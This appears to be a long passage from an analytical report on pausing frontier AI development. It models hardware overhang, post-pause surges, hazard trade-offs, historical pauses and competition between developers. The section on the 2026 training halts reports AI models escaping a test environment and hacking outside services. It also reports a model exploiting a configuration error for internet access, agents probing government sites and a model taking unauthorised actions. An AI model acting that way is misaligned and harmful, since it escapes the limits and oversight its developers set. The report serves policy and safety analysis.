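If a developer pauses for the first 12 months, during which research capacity doubles, then $C = 2 - 1 = 1$. Without a pause, the takeoff period ends at month 18, when $e^{\gamma t_0}$ is $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.83. With the pause, it ends when $e^{\gamma t_p}$ reaches 3.83, at month 23.2. The 12-month pause delays the finish by only 5.2 months, because the developer missed the year in which it had the least compute.

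The figures in the next table are calculated from Gan's formula. He does not report a result for each case. The last column shows how long AI takes to cover the upper half of his capability scale.

| Pause at the start | Takeoff period ends | Crossing after the pause | Upper half of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| 12 months | Month 23.2 | 11.2 months | 2.1 months |
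| 24 months | Month 30.5 | 6.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 36 months | Month 39.6 | 3.6 months | 0.8 months |

After a three-year pause, AI would go from automating the coding in AI research to beating top experts at virtually everything in less than four months. It would cross the upper half of the scale in about 24 days. A government that needed two months to notice and respond would barely have time to do so while AI was crossing the upper half after a one-year pause, and would not have enough time after a longer one.

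The extra speed is greatest immediately after the pause. A developer that resumes after a one-year pause at first does research twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without the pause. By the last milestone it is only 35% faster, because it would have acquired much more compute by then even without the pause. After a three-year pause, research is 8 times as fast at first and 3.5 times as fast by the last milestone.

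AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities for a developer that resumes after a pause. It might catch up with where it would have been, or it might continue at its old rate from where it stopped. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two, and Gan's formula also gives a result in between. By that formula, the developer makes up 6.8 of the 12 months lost to a one-year pause and 14.4 of the 36 months lost to a three-year pause. It could never make up more than 18 months, because the whole crossing takes 18 months without a pause.

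Developers may catch up less than this after a pause. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run probably goes better for a developer that did one a tenth of the size the year before. Progress also brings in revenue, investors, skilled staff, useful data and better research tools, and a paused developer would get less of all of these. Investors might also buy fewer chips if they could not expect better models from them, whereas Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever happens to development.

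On the other hand, people would keep using existing models during a pause, and serving them takes a lot of hardware. gw's account of OpenAI's burst of progress in pretraining after two stalled years also suggests that a developer can catch up quickly. The table's crossing times seem reasonable if investment in chips continues, but too short if it doesn't.

The growth rate of compute makes little difference. Gan's fourfold yearly growth matches the long-run trend in the compute used to train machine-learning models, but the world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025. With threefold growth and the same 18-month takeoff period, the crossing after a one-year pause would take 12.1 months instead of 11.2.

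### Whether a faster crossing is more dangerous

Whether spending less time at each capability level is worse depends on where the danger comes from. Gan uses Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard builds up with time spent at a level. For example, a deployed model that might act against its developer's intentions has more opportunities to do so the longer it is in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a higher level, where a newly trained model may have properties that nobody has discovered.

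A developer that moves quickly through the takeoff period spends less time with each dangerous model, so it accumulates less state hazard. But it still has to take every step, and in Gan's baseline each step carries the same total danger whether it takes a week or a year, because the step hazard in any month is proportional to the speed of progress.

Suppose safety researchers learn nothing useful, either during the pause or afterwards. Let $h(t)$ be the monthly state hazard of the model that the developer would have at month $t$ without a pause. A pause of $\delta$ months that begins at month $z$ then changes the cumulative hazard by

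$$\Delta H = \delta\,h(z) - \int_{z}^{18} h(t)\,\frac{C}{C + e^{\gamma t}}\,dt.$$

The first term is the danger of keeping the current model in use for $\delta$ extra months. The integral is the danger the developer avoids by getting through the later levels faster. A cumulative hazard of $H$ gives a catastrophe probability of $1 - e^{-H}$, where catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

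Gan's scenario takes its 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's example and divides the hazard equally between state and step. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is relatively harmless, and removes 0.201 afterwards. Because of the overhang, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

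A later pause means waiting with a more dangerous model. For a 12-month pause, the two terms are equal if it starts at month 12.8, and any later start raises the probability of catastrophe. If the developer pauses halfway up the capability scale, at month 15.1, the probability rises from 75% to about 83% under the formula. The model at that point has a monthly state hazard more than twenty times that of the first model. When Gan lengthens the takeoff period to 36 months, the pattern is the same, but an early pause lowers the probability by only 2.3 points and the break-even start moves to month 30.

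People who object to pausing would probably reject the assumption that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges this objection and credits it to Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. If hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, faster progress after a pause could add risk.

Monthly step hazard might instead rise with the square of speed, so that taking a step twice as fast would make it twice as dangerous. The next table compares this assumption with the proportional rule in Gan's scenario, again with no safety learning. All the figures except the full-speed one and the 12-month result under the proportional rule are calculated from his hazard functions.

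| Pause at the start | Catastrophe probability, step hazard proportional to speed | Catastrophe probability, step hazard rising with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 70% | 78% |
| 24 months | 65% | 85% |
| 36 months | 62% | 95% |

Depending on the assumptions, a three-year pause is either the best option in the table or by far the worst. For a 12-month pause at the start, the break-even power is about 1.6. If step hazard rises more steeply, the pause does more harm than good unless researchers learn something during it.

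Nobody has measured this power. It is probably above one, because much of the work that makes a step safer takes calendar time. Testers need weeks to examine a new model, and governments and auditors need longer to respond to the findings. AI Impacts adds that time is especially valuable near the end, when researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous models look like. These are reasons to doubt the proportional rule, but they don't show that the power is as high as 1.6.

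Researchers would presumably learn something during the pause, though, and what they learn could matter much more than speed. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. At that productivity, if a developer pauses for 12 months from month 1.5, moves its capability-research compute to safety, and then resumes at full speed with all its new hardware, the probability falls to 20%, even though the developer makes no attempt to avoid the surge. The objection is therefore strongest when a pause would produce little useful safety research. The productivity figure is a guess, so the result doesn't show that a pause would work.

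The length of the pause matters for the same reason. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks and months after AGI-level systems exist, quickly for perhaps another year, and then more slowly. The overhang keeps growing for as long as hardware does. If both claims are right, each extra year of a pause adds less safety progress than the one before and makes the eventual restart faster.

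### Restarting slowly

A developer that resumes with more hardware doesn't have to use it for capability research. Let $K(t)$ be its total compute, $G$ the growth rate of that compute, and $x_0$ the share that goes to capability research at full speed. If the developer starts $\delta$ months late and reduces the share to $x_0 e^{-G\delta}$, then at every stage $u$ of the crossing

$$x_0 e^{-G\delta} K(\delta + u) = x_0 K(u).$$

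The left side is the late developer's research compute, and the right side is what it would have had at the same stage without the delay. Since the two are equal, the late developer follows the original path exactly, with every milestone $\delta$ months later.

In Gan's scenario compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late needs one eighth of its compute for capability research instead of one half. With a two-year delay it needs one thirty-second, and with a three-year delay less than 1%. The crossing still takes 18 months. The surge in the earlier tables happens only if the developer puts the extra hardware into capability research.

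After a one-year pause, a developer could devote 12.5% of its compute to capability research and the usual 5% to safety, leaving 82.5% for customers, up from 45% before the pause. If it moved its research compute to safety during the pause, Gan's scenario gives a 15% probability of catastrophe with this slow restart. The version that resumes at full speed gives 20%, though it also starts six weeks later. Slower progress gives safety researchers more months to work.

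If safety research achieves nothing, the surge becomes the safer option under the proportional rule. A slow restart has the same state hazard and step hazard as the original path, plus a year of waiting with the first model, so it raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 75.7%. The surge lowers it to 70%. The only benefits of a slow restart are that it gives researchers time and protects against the possibility that fast steps are especially dangerous.

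Customers lose more under more cautious versions. A developer could devote all its compute to safety for a year, then follow the slow path and give safety all the compute that capability research doesn't need. At the productivity Gan assumes, this reduces the probability of catastrophe to 2%, but customers get no service for 30 months. He also looks for the plan of this kind that takes the least from customers while keeping the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling. Under that plan, the developer pauses for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Over five years customers lose 4.1% of the value of the service, and the probability of catastrophe is 8%.

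A slow restart requires a rule that lasts after the pause. A developer with four times its old compute, and permission to use one eighth of it for research, could speed up at any time by using more. Inspectors would have to tell the permitted uses apart. Gan cites work suggesting that they could distinguish training from inference, but he notes that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. The restart would therefore be easier to check if most of the spare compute served customers than if it went to what the developer called safety research. A slow restart also delays every milestone by the full length of the pause, which matters if a rival is close behind.

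AI Impacts similarly concludes that a limit on the size of training runs leads to a burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then catch up. A limit could end suddenly if it expires without renewal, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after an alarming advance by a foreign rival. AI Impacts recommends planning from the start how the limit will end, perhaps by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits.

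For example, suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for two years while developers' compute quadruples annually. At the end, developers could do runs 16 times larger than the limit allows. If governments abolish the limit, the largest runs can grow 16-fold at once. If they instead raise it eightfold a year, the gap halves each year and closes after four years. The largest runs still grow faster than they did before the freeze, but developers and inspectors see models of several intermediate sizes.

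Carlsmith also favours requirements that apply at each new level of capability, and thinks it is a mistake to picture restraint mainly as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving to the next level, and officials could adjust the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. Having more hardware would not by itself entitle a developer to go faster.

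### Stopping chips or algorithms as well

Governments could also try to keep the surplus from accumulating. The next table applies Gan's model to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with different assumptions about what continues during that year. As a simplification, it treats a threefold improvement in methods as three times the research compute. It also assumes that normal growth in compute resumes after the pause.

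| What happens during the 12-month pause | Crossing after the pause |
|---|---|
| Compute and methods stand still | 18 months |
| Compute doubles, methods stand still | 14.4 months |
| Compute stands still, methods improve threefold | 12.5 months |
| Compute quadruples, methods stand still | 11.2 months |
| Compute quadruples, methods improve threefold | 7.3 months |

Stopping the growth of compute removes the hardware part of the surge. Carlsmith explains that this might be feasible because advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But a halt to chip production would affect everyone who uses the chips, not only the developers of the most capable models. Engineers could also keep improving chip designs, so production might resume with much better chips.

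Whether halting chip production makes the pause safer also depends on how step hazard scales with speed. In Gan's scenario, with no safety learning, a year's pause without compute growth raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points, because it only adds a year of waiting. If compute keeps growing during the pause, the probability falls by 4.7 points if step hazard is proportional to speed, but rises by 2.7 points if step hazard increases with the square of speed.

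Algorithmic progress is harder to stop. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Three years at the central rate would reduce the compute needed about 23-fold. The reduction would be about sixfold at the slow end of the interval and nearly 150-fold at the fast end. Over the same period, compute per dollar would grow only 3.4-fold.

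Progress would probably slow during a pause. Carlsmith expects this if researchers have less compute for experiments and fewer people work on AI. AI Impacts doubts that developers would find many more improvements just because they could no longer do larger training runs. People who are good at scaling up models may not be good at inventing new methods, and some improvements become possible or worthwhile only in large models. However, AI systems that do research could speed up progress, especially if a pause began after they had become good at it.

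A government could ban some AI research within its borders. Carlsmith thinks this would deter most people, as existing bans on certain biological and chemical research do. Countries that distrust each other would find it much harder to check on each other's research, because algorithmic research doesn't need conspicuous buildings and equipment. He finds the surveillance they would need to be confident of each other's compliance "extremely scary in itself". He thinks a large coalition could probably restrict compute well enough to prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but he doubts this would work for decades.

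Any fixed limit on compute would weaken as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, governments have to cut the permitted size of training runs to one eighth after two years to keep the same models out of reach. Carlsmith therefore suggests limits that tighten over time. Developers would then face stricter limits while their hardware improved, so the gap between what they could do and what they were allowed to do would grow, and so would the surge if the agreement collapsed.

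Growing hardware can also weaken an agreement before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after two years of compute growth, it would need only 5.7 months, leaving the leader less than half as long to notice and respond. This gives governments a reason to limit chips during a pause even if passing through human level faster would not itself be more dangerous.

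## What followed past pauses in technology and in AI

The case for a surge after a pause has so far rested on calculations, which assume that developers with more hardware would use it to catch up. We can also look at technologies that stopped for a while as the things they depended on kept improving. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for cases in which fast catch-up followed, and reported in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* that he had found no good examples.

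### A search through several hundred graphs

Many technologies have one input that matters far more than the others, such as chips for AI or engines for vehicles. Heninger wanted cases in which something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, interrupted its progress while the input kept improving. If overhang is common, a graph of the technology's progress should show a clear trend, then a flat stretch, then a fast rise back to the old trend.

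He looked for this shape in two collections. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and output over time. AI Impacts' own study of sudden technological progress has 21 case studies, mostly of record performance. When a graph had roughly the right shape, he looked up the causes of the pause and the recovery. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

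A surge also depends on the restriction ending suddenly and on developers then being able to catch up. These are the two conditions in *Cruxes for overhang*, which Zach Stein-Perlman wrote for AI Impacts. The table compares Heninger's main cases with these requirements.

| Case | External cause? | Did the input keep improving? | Did the restriction end fully? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
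| Land speed record, 1939–1963 | Yes, war | Yes, jet engines | Yes | Two years of very fast progress, still short of the old trend |
| Fibre-optic cables | No | – | – | Fast return to the trend |
| Particle accelerators | No | – | – | Fast growth after each new design |
| Alcohol in the US, 1920–1933 | Yes, Prohibition | Probably | Yes | Lower consumption than before, no usable cost data |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Yes, a moratorium | Not studied | No | Strict guidelines |
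| Nuclear power since the 1960s | Yes, safety rules | Not studied | No | Much higher costs |

Only the land speed record and Prohibition come close to meeting the conditions. One produced a partial surge, and there isn't enough data to tell whether the other produced one.

### Fast cars, cables and alcohol

Progress in the land speed record stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into more important work. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little further progress until 1963. Engines kept improving during this time. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't get them easily until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the trend of the 1920s and 1930s before another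 pause began.

The war explains only the first six years of a 24-year stall. For most of the rest, jet engines existed, but people trying to break the record couldn't easily buy one. Heninger also points out that the record has little strategic or economic value. Even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, and with more money at stake somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner. AI developers have far more money and buy new chips as soon as they can get them, so any catch-up in AI would probably start with less delay.

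The graph for fibre-optic cables best fits the predicted shape, but nobody outside the industry caused the pause. Its long upward trend combines several generations of cable, each of which improved quickly and then ran into limits. Engineers could usually move to the next generation by changing one thing. The move from the third to the fourth required three simultaneous changes, so it came late and brought a larger jump. Particle accelerators have a similar history, with three such waves between about 1930 and 2010.

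Heninger sets these two cases aside because they provide little evidence about pauses imposed by a government. But they do resemble OpenAI's stall in pretraining, which also had technical causes and didn't stop researchers from working on the problem.

Prohibition looks like a better test of a ban. American industry became much more efficient between 1920 and 1933, and producers in other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers might have returned with much cheaper methods. Heninger could not find comparable costs from before and after Prohibition, because officials recorded wholesale prices of particular goods before it and total spending or production after it. Americans drank less after the ban than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. But consumption is a poor substitute for cost, because the ban ended during the Great Depression and many people had presumably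 lost the habit of drinking.

Heninger compares what people expect of AI after a pause with what they expect of nuclear power. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Nuclear advocates say that more reasonable rules could cut construction costs about tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If they reasoned as people do about AI overhang, they would extend the old trend to the present and predict reactors a million times cheaper than today's. Heninger admits that costs would probably not have followed that trend for so long, and he fitted it to only four years of data, 1963 to 1966. Steel and concrete have also improved far more slowly than chips, so even believers in hardware overhang have little reason to expect a large overhang for reactors.

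### How much the search can tell

Heninger concluded that after a ban, AI progress would be more likely to resume at its old rate or a slower one than to surge, if the ban ended at all. He still thought overhang plausible enough to worry about. Many of his graphs showed pauses followed by similar or slower growth, which is good evidence that a surge is not the normal result of a pause. But he does not say how many of those pauses had an external cause, and that number matters more than the hundreds of graphs he searched. If surges followed half of all externally caused pauses, a sample of two would still contain no surge a quarter of the time.

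How fast the input improves also matters. Suppose a technology stops for five years while its main input improves 3% a year. The input would be only 16% better by the end, and the catch-up would be hard to see on a noisy graph. Over the same five years, compute per dollar growing 1.5-fold a year would become 7.6 times better. A search through ordinary technologies could therefore miss an effect that is small for them but would be large for AI.

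His standard is also stricter than the argument against pausing requires. He looked for a return to the old trend, but a surge could be dangerous even if developers made up only part of the lost time, and in Gan's model they never make up all of it. If a partial catch-up counts, the land speed record is an example of overhang.

Readers of the post proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. It practically stopped construction of new battleships until it lapsed in 1936. Meanwhile, designers learned to build more capable ships within the weight limits, and aircraft improved enormously. During the Second World War, the United States built ten battleships and 141 aircraft carriers. The reader who argued hardest for this example counted each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one and calculated that American carrier strength rose about eightfold between the start of the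 war and 1945.

Heninger checked the naval example against figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. He decided he couldn't trust the figures, because they mixed warships with support ships and some appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. A naval historian in the discussion added that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that otherwise it would not have had more than thirty full-sized ones in 1945, with or without a treaty. This seems a decisive problem for the example. Countries decide how many ships to build largely according to whom they expect to fight, so a burst of shipbuilding is little evidence of what a pause does to technology. Improved aircraft are a closer parallel to AI chips, because they made each new carrier more useful than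 one from the 1920s.

Another reader thought deep learning was the best example, since researchers have often beaten earlier results soon after getting better hardware, just by trying methods that the old machines couldn't run. None of those episodes followed a ban, but they do support one of Stein-Perlman's conditions, that AI researchers can turn extra hardware into progress quickly.

### Reasons a surge may fail to appear

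Heninger's explanations for why examples are missing matter more for AI than the number of examples, because they can be checked against today's AI industry.

Temporary bans tend to last. The coalition that won a ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, and by then it only has to defend the existing rules, while the industry it opposed has probably lost money and influence. Even when a ban ends, the rules that replace it are often stricter than those that preceded it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines that prohibited some experiments. Regulators have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

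This explanation is fairly convincing for a law but much less so for a company's own decision, which the company can reverse at any time. AI developers might also keep more of their political influence than Heninger expects of a banned industry, because they could still sell their existing models under a ban on training larger ones. A ban that outlasts its deadline makes a surge less likely in any particular year, but it also gives hardware more time to accumulate, so the surge would be larger if the ban did collapse.

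A ban on a technology may drive money and people elsewhere. New technologies often lose money at first and depend on investors who expect large profits later. A ban gives those investors, and students choosing a career, reason to think the profits may never come. Heninger expects that capital could return soon after a ban ended but that recruiting people again would take longer.

AI companies depend less on promises than they did in 2023. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had more demand for its Astra model than it could serve, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones. A one-year ban on training new models would not put a company with that much demand out of business. Investors who had funded the development of much bigger models would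 still have reason to cut back, particularly if they thought the ban would last.

The loss of staff may matter less too, because AI agents now do part of the work. A developer that lost half its researchers in a long pause would still have all its agents when it resumed. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's reported figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though this measures how much the agents work rather than the value of what they produce.

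A pause in a technology may reduce demand for its inputs. Heninger thinks the usual overhang argument wrongly assumes that chips would improve as fast during a pause as without one. The pause in land speed records didn't affect makers of jet engines, because record cars were a negligible part of their market. AI developers are the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI would affect chip makers immediately. Land speed records are the only case with any catch-up, and also the case in which the input depended least on the paused technology, as his explanation predicts.

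How far demand would fall depends on what the pause covers. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users, and a ban on training would not affect that use. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips normally triples each year and that a pause halves the number of new chips bought for each chip already in use. The stock would then double each year, reaching 8 times its original size after three years instead of 27 times. Chip makers with lower sales would also spend less on new designs. Both effects would make the surplus much smaller, but an eightfold increase is still large enough to cause a surge.

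For a long pause in AI, the fall in demand seems the strongest of the three explanations, because it depends on who buys the chips and holds even if the politics of the ban don't go as Heninger expects. It is weak for a pause of a few months, because buyers have already signed contracts for years of capacity.

### Technologies that help design their successors

A more basic objection to drawing conclusions from cars and cables is that neither can do research, whereas AI systems already write much of the code for experiments on their successors. If a pause forbade new training runs but let developers keep using existing models for research, agents could look for better methods and design better chips in the meantime. When the pause ended, developers would have more hardware and a backlog of ideas to try on it.

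Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, and AI's contribution to its own development is becoming much larger. Heninger's sample contains no case in which a government stopped a technology that helps improve itself and then let it resume, so the historical record might greatly underestimate catch-up in AI after a pause.

The objection depends on what the pause allows. Agents that don't improve can still accumulate ideas, but the feedback loop can't run until developers train a better model. The agents also need compute to test their ideas, and a strict pause might limit experiments as well as large training runs. A ban on all capability research would remove most of the effect, if inspectors could enforce it.

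### The training halts of 2026

In 2026 leading AI developers interrupted their own training for safety reasons. In July several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be good enough at cyberattacks to reach a threshold at which the company's own policy required a pause.

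OpenAI described its response in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, while smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued. It held back its largest planned run for longer, and later reported that it had restarted the run on 28 August after meeting new security requirements.

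Training stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives this as the cause and 1 October as the date training resumed. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the halt at 11 days, so it began around 20 September. OpenAI announced the halt several days later, within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, so early reports connected the halt with that behavior.

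Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

Little of the hardware seems to have stood idle. Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI had moved a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment research and monitoring, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. Reuters reports that during the September halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The shortage that closed ChatGPT Pro to new subscribers came between the two halts, when Astra was already serving customers. If a longer pause went the same way, the surplus chips would be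 doing other work, and a developer could reassign them to training when the pause ended.

OpenAI resumed work in stages. It checked each type of research separately and moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. In mid-August, it still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold. Security engineering limited the speed of the restart, so more chips would not have made it faster.

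The halts also left restrictions behind, much as the recombinant DNA moratorium did. OpenAI now blocks internet access during frontier training, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers. A developer whose compute quadruples each year gains about 5% in two weeks. Monitoring would use more than that gain, so after a two-week pause the developer would have about 12% less usable compute for monitored work than before.

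### Whether such short halts can test the claim

The past AI pauses are not a useful test of the overhang argument. In Gan's model, a two-week pause at the start of the takeoff period makes research about 3% faster when it resumes and delays the end of the period by five days instead of fourteen. Nobody could detect a nine-day difference in the timing of AI progress, since the gaps between model releases vary by much more than that. The pauses were also partial, and each company could keep improving its methods throughout.

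A fast advance after the halts would not be good evidence for the overhang argument. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by November, but the company's pretraining had begun to accelerate in February, months before it stopped anything. Steady progress after October would not refute the argument either, because the argument predicts almost no visible effect from so short a pause.

The halts do provide evidence about some of the argument's assumptions. Developers stopped before any law required it, found other uses for their compute, and resumed under tighter rules. However, the companies had set those rules themselves and could loosen them under pressure from competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

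OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). At the growth rates in Gan's model, a pause would have to last about seven months for research to resume 1.5 times as fast. Analysts might struggle to detect even an effect of that size, since METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had a margin of error wider than the effect, even though METR had inside access.

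## How competition shortens a pause

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their training for only weeks at a time in 2026, too briefly for a rival to gain much ground. If a leading developer stopped for seven months or a year, a rival could easily catch up before training resumed.

Bostrom nevertheless finds a pause by a single front-runner relatively attractive. The front-runner uses some or all of its technological lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends once a competitor catches up. If the case for more precautions is very strong, the competitor might agree to pause too, but this becomes harder to sustain with each additional developer that catches up. Bostrom adds that fierce competition reduces the opportunity for such a pause.

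### Lead and catch-up time

The front-runner's lead is the number of months since it had its rival's present capability. The catch-up time is the number of months the rival would need to match the front-runner if the front-runner paused. The two would be equal if the rival took the same steps at the same pace as the front-runner did. In practice, the rival may slow down because the front-runner is no longer producing anything new to learn from, or speed up because the rival's own compute is growing.

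Gan models both effects in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the simplest version, the follower's capability $F_B$ grows through its own research at a constant rate $a$. It also learns from the leader, whose capability is $F$, and this closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a + \delta\,(F - F_B).$$

If the follower has been keeping pace and the leader halts with a gap of $G_0$, the lead $L$ and the catch-up time $T$ are

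$$L = \frac{G_0}{a + \delta G_0} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right).$$

Suppose the lead is six months and the follower gets 80% of its progress from the leader. At first it closes one sixth of the gap each month. When half the gap remains, it has half as much left to learn from the leader, so its speed has fallen to 60% of its initial speed. Just before it catches up, it has only its own research and moves at 20% of its initial speed. Catching up takes 12 months in total, twice the lead.

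The 12 months are an input to Gan's model. The AI Futures Project judged that the lead was four to eight months and that catching up would take about 12. Gan assumed a six-month lead and chose the rate of learning that makes the catch-up time 12 months. In his full version, where compute and research productivity also grow, the follower must then get 81% of its initial progress from the leader, a share nobody has measured. The model explains how a six-month lead could support a year's pause, but it is not independent evidence that such a lead would.

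The result changes substantially if the follower does more of its own research. The next table gives Gan's results for a follower that is always six months behind the leader. The first column compares the follower's own research with the leader's at the same capability and date.

| Pace of follower's own research | Initial progress from learning | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of the leader's | 81% | 12.0 months |
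| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% (equal compute) | None | 4.4 months |

The pace of research rises with the square root of compute in this model, so a follower moving at 13% of the leader's pace would have less than 2% of the leader's research compute. If a follower had a tenth of that compute and used it equally well, its research would run at about 32% of the leader's pace. It would then catch up in roughly eight or nine months.

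A rival with equal compute needs less time than the lead itself, because it covers the same ground with more hardware than the leader had. Research capacity doubles every 12 months in Gan's model. The rival has to supply as much research as the leader did over the last $L$ months, which takes

$$T = 12\log_2\left(2 - 2^{-L/12}\right)$$

months. That is 2.6 months for a three-month lead, 4.4 months for a six-month lead and 7 months for a lead of a whole year.

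### How large the leads are

The equal-compute case fits the leading American companies best. Early in 2026, Bostrom thought it was unclear who was ahead and put any lead at a few months. By September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considered Anthropic the winner so far, as it had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. In November, its Claude Fable 5.2 did better than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up and on Epoch AI's own work tasks, but the two models came out in the same month. These score gaps do not convert directly into a lead in months, and both companies also have unreleased models.

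OpenAI had more chips than Anthropic at the end of 2025. The formula therefore implies that if Anthropic paused with a three-month lead, OpenAI would catch up in less than three months.

The gap between countries is probably larger. Brookings puts China's top models "several months or more" behind American ones and says that export controls and limited capital leave Chinese companies short of compute. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. China's own research may therefore be slow enough that, if American development paused, China would take longer to catch up than the current gap suggests.

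Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese AI developers by 2028. To do so, they would have to stop evasion of chip export controls and "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. The lead is a target, and Anthropic describes Chinese developers as close behind now. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models.

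In Gan's model, such measures would lengthen a pause, but not from one year to several. Halving the rate at which the follower learns lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader with a large advantage in compute can make its lead last longer by slowing down. In Gan's main case, the leader normally gives half its compute to capability research. If it gives only 0.86%, the follower never overtakes it, and the takeoff period lasts about 47 months instead of 18. At 0.5%, with a quarter of its compute going to safety, the leader loses its lead after about 20 months. A leader whose rival has equal compute can't slow down this way, because it has to match the rival's research share to stay in front.

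If the leader stays paused for 36 months, the follower passes it, but the leader still finishes first after resuming at full speed. This is because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead, and its own research is slow. Losing the lead temporarily would matter most if the follower could use that time for something decisive, such as gaining a military advantage. Rivalry also discourages the slow restart that would avoid a hardware surge.

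On Gan's assumptions, a country that pauses alone can still reduce the danger considerably. If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the probability falls to 29%, and if both pause, it falls to 27%. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes the takeoff period. If the follower's programme remains dangerous after that, the probability is 79% even when both countries pause for two years, compared with 7% under the original assumption.

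Rivalry also affects when a leader should slow down. A domestic rule that caps monthly risk mostly slows development near the end, when the models are most dangerous. In Gan's model, the probability that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% under such a rule, but the global probability rises from 80% to 97% because the follower catches up at high capability. Extra time may be most useful to safety researchers in this late stage, but giving up a lead is also most dangerous then if a rival is close behind.

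### The race to the precipice

A leading team might not use even the time its lead gives it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) shows why, using a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

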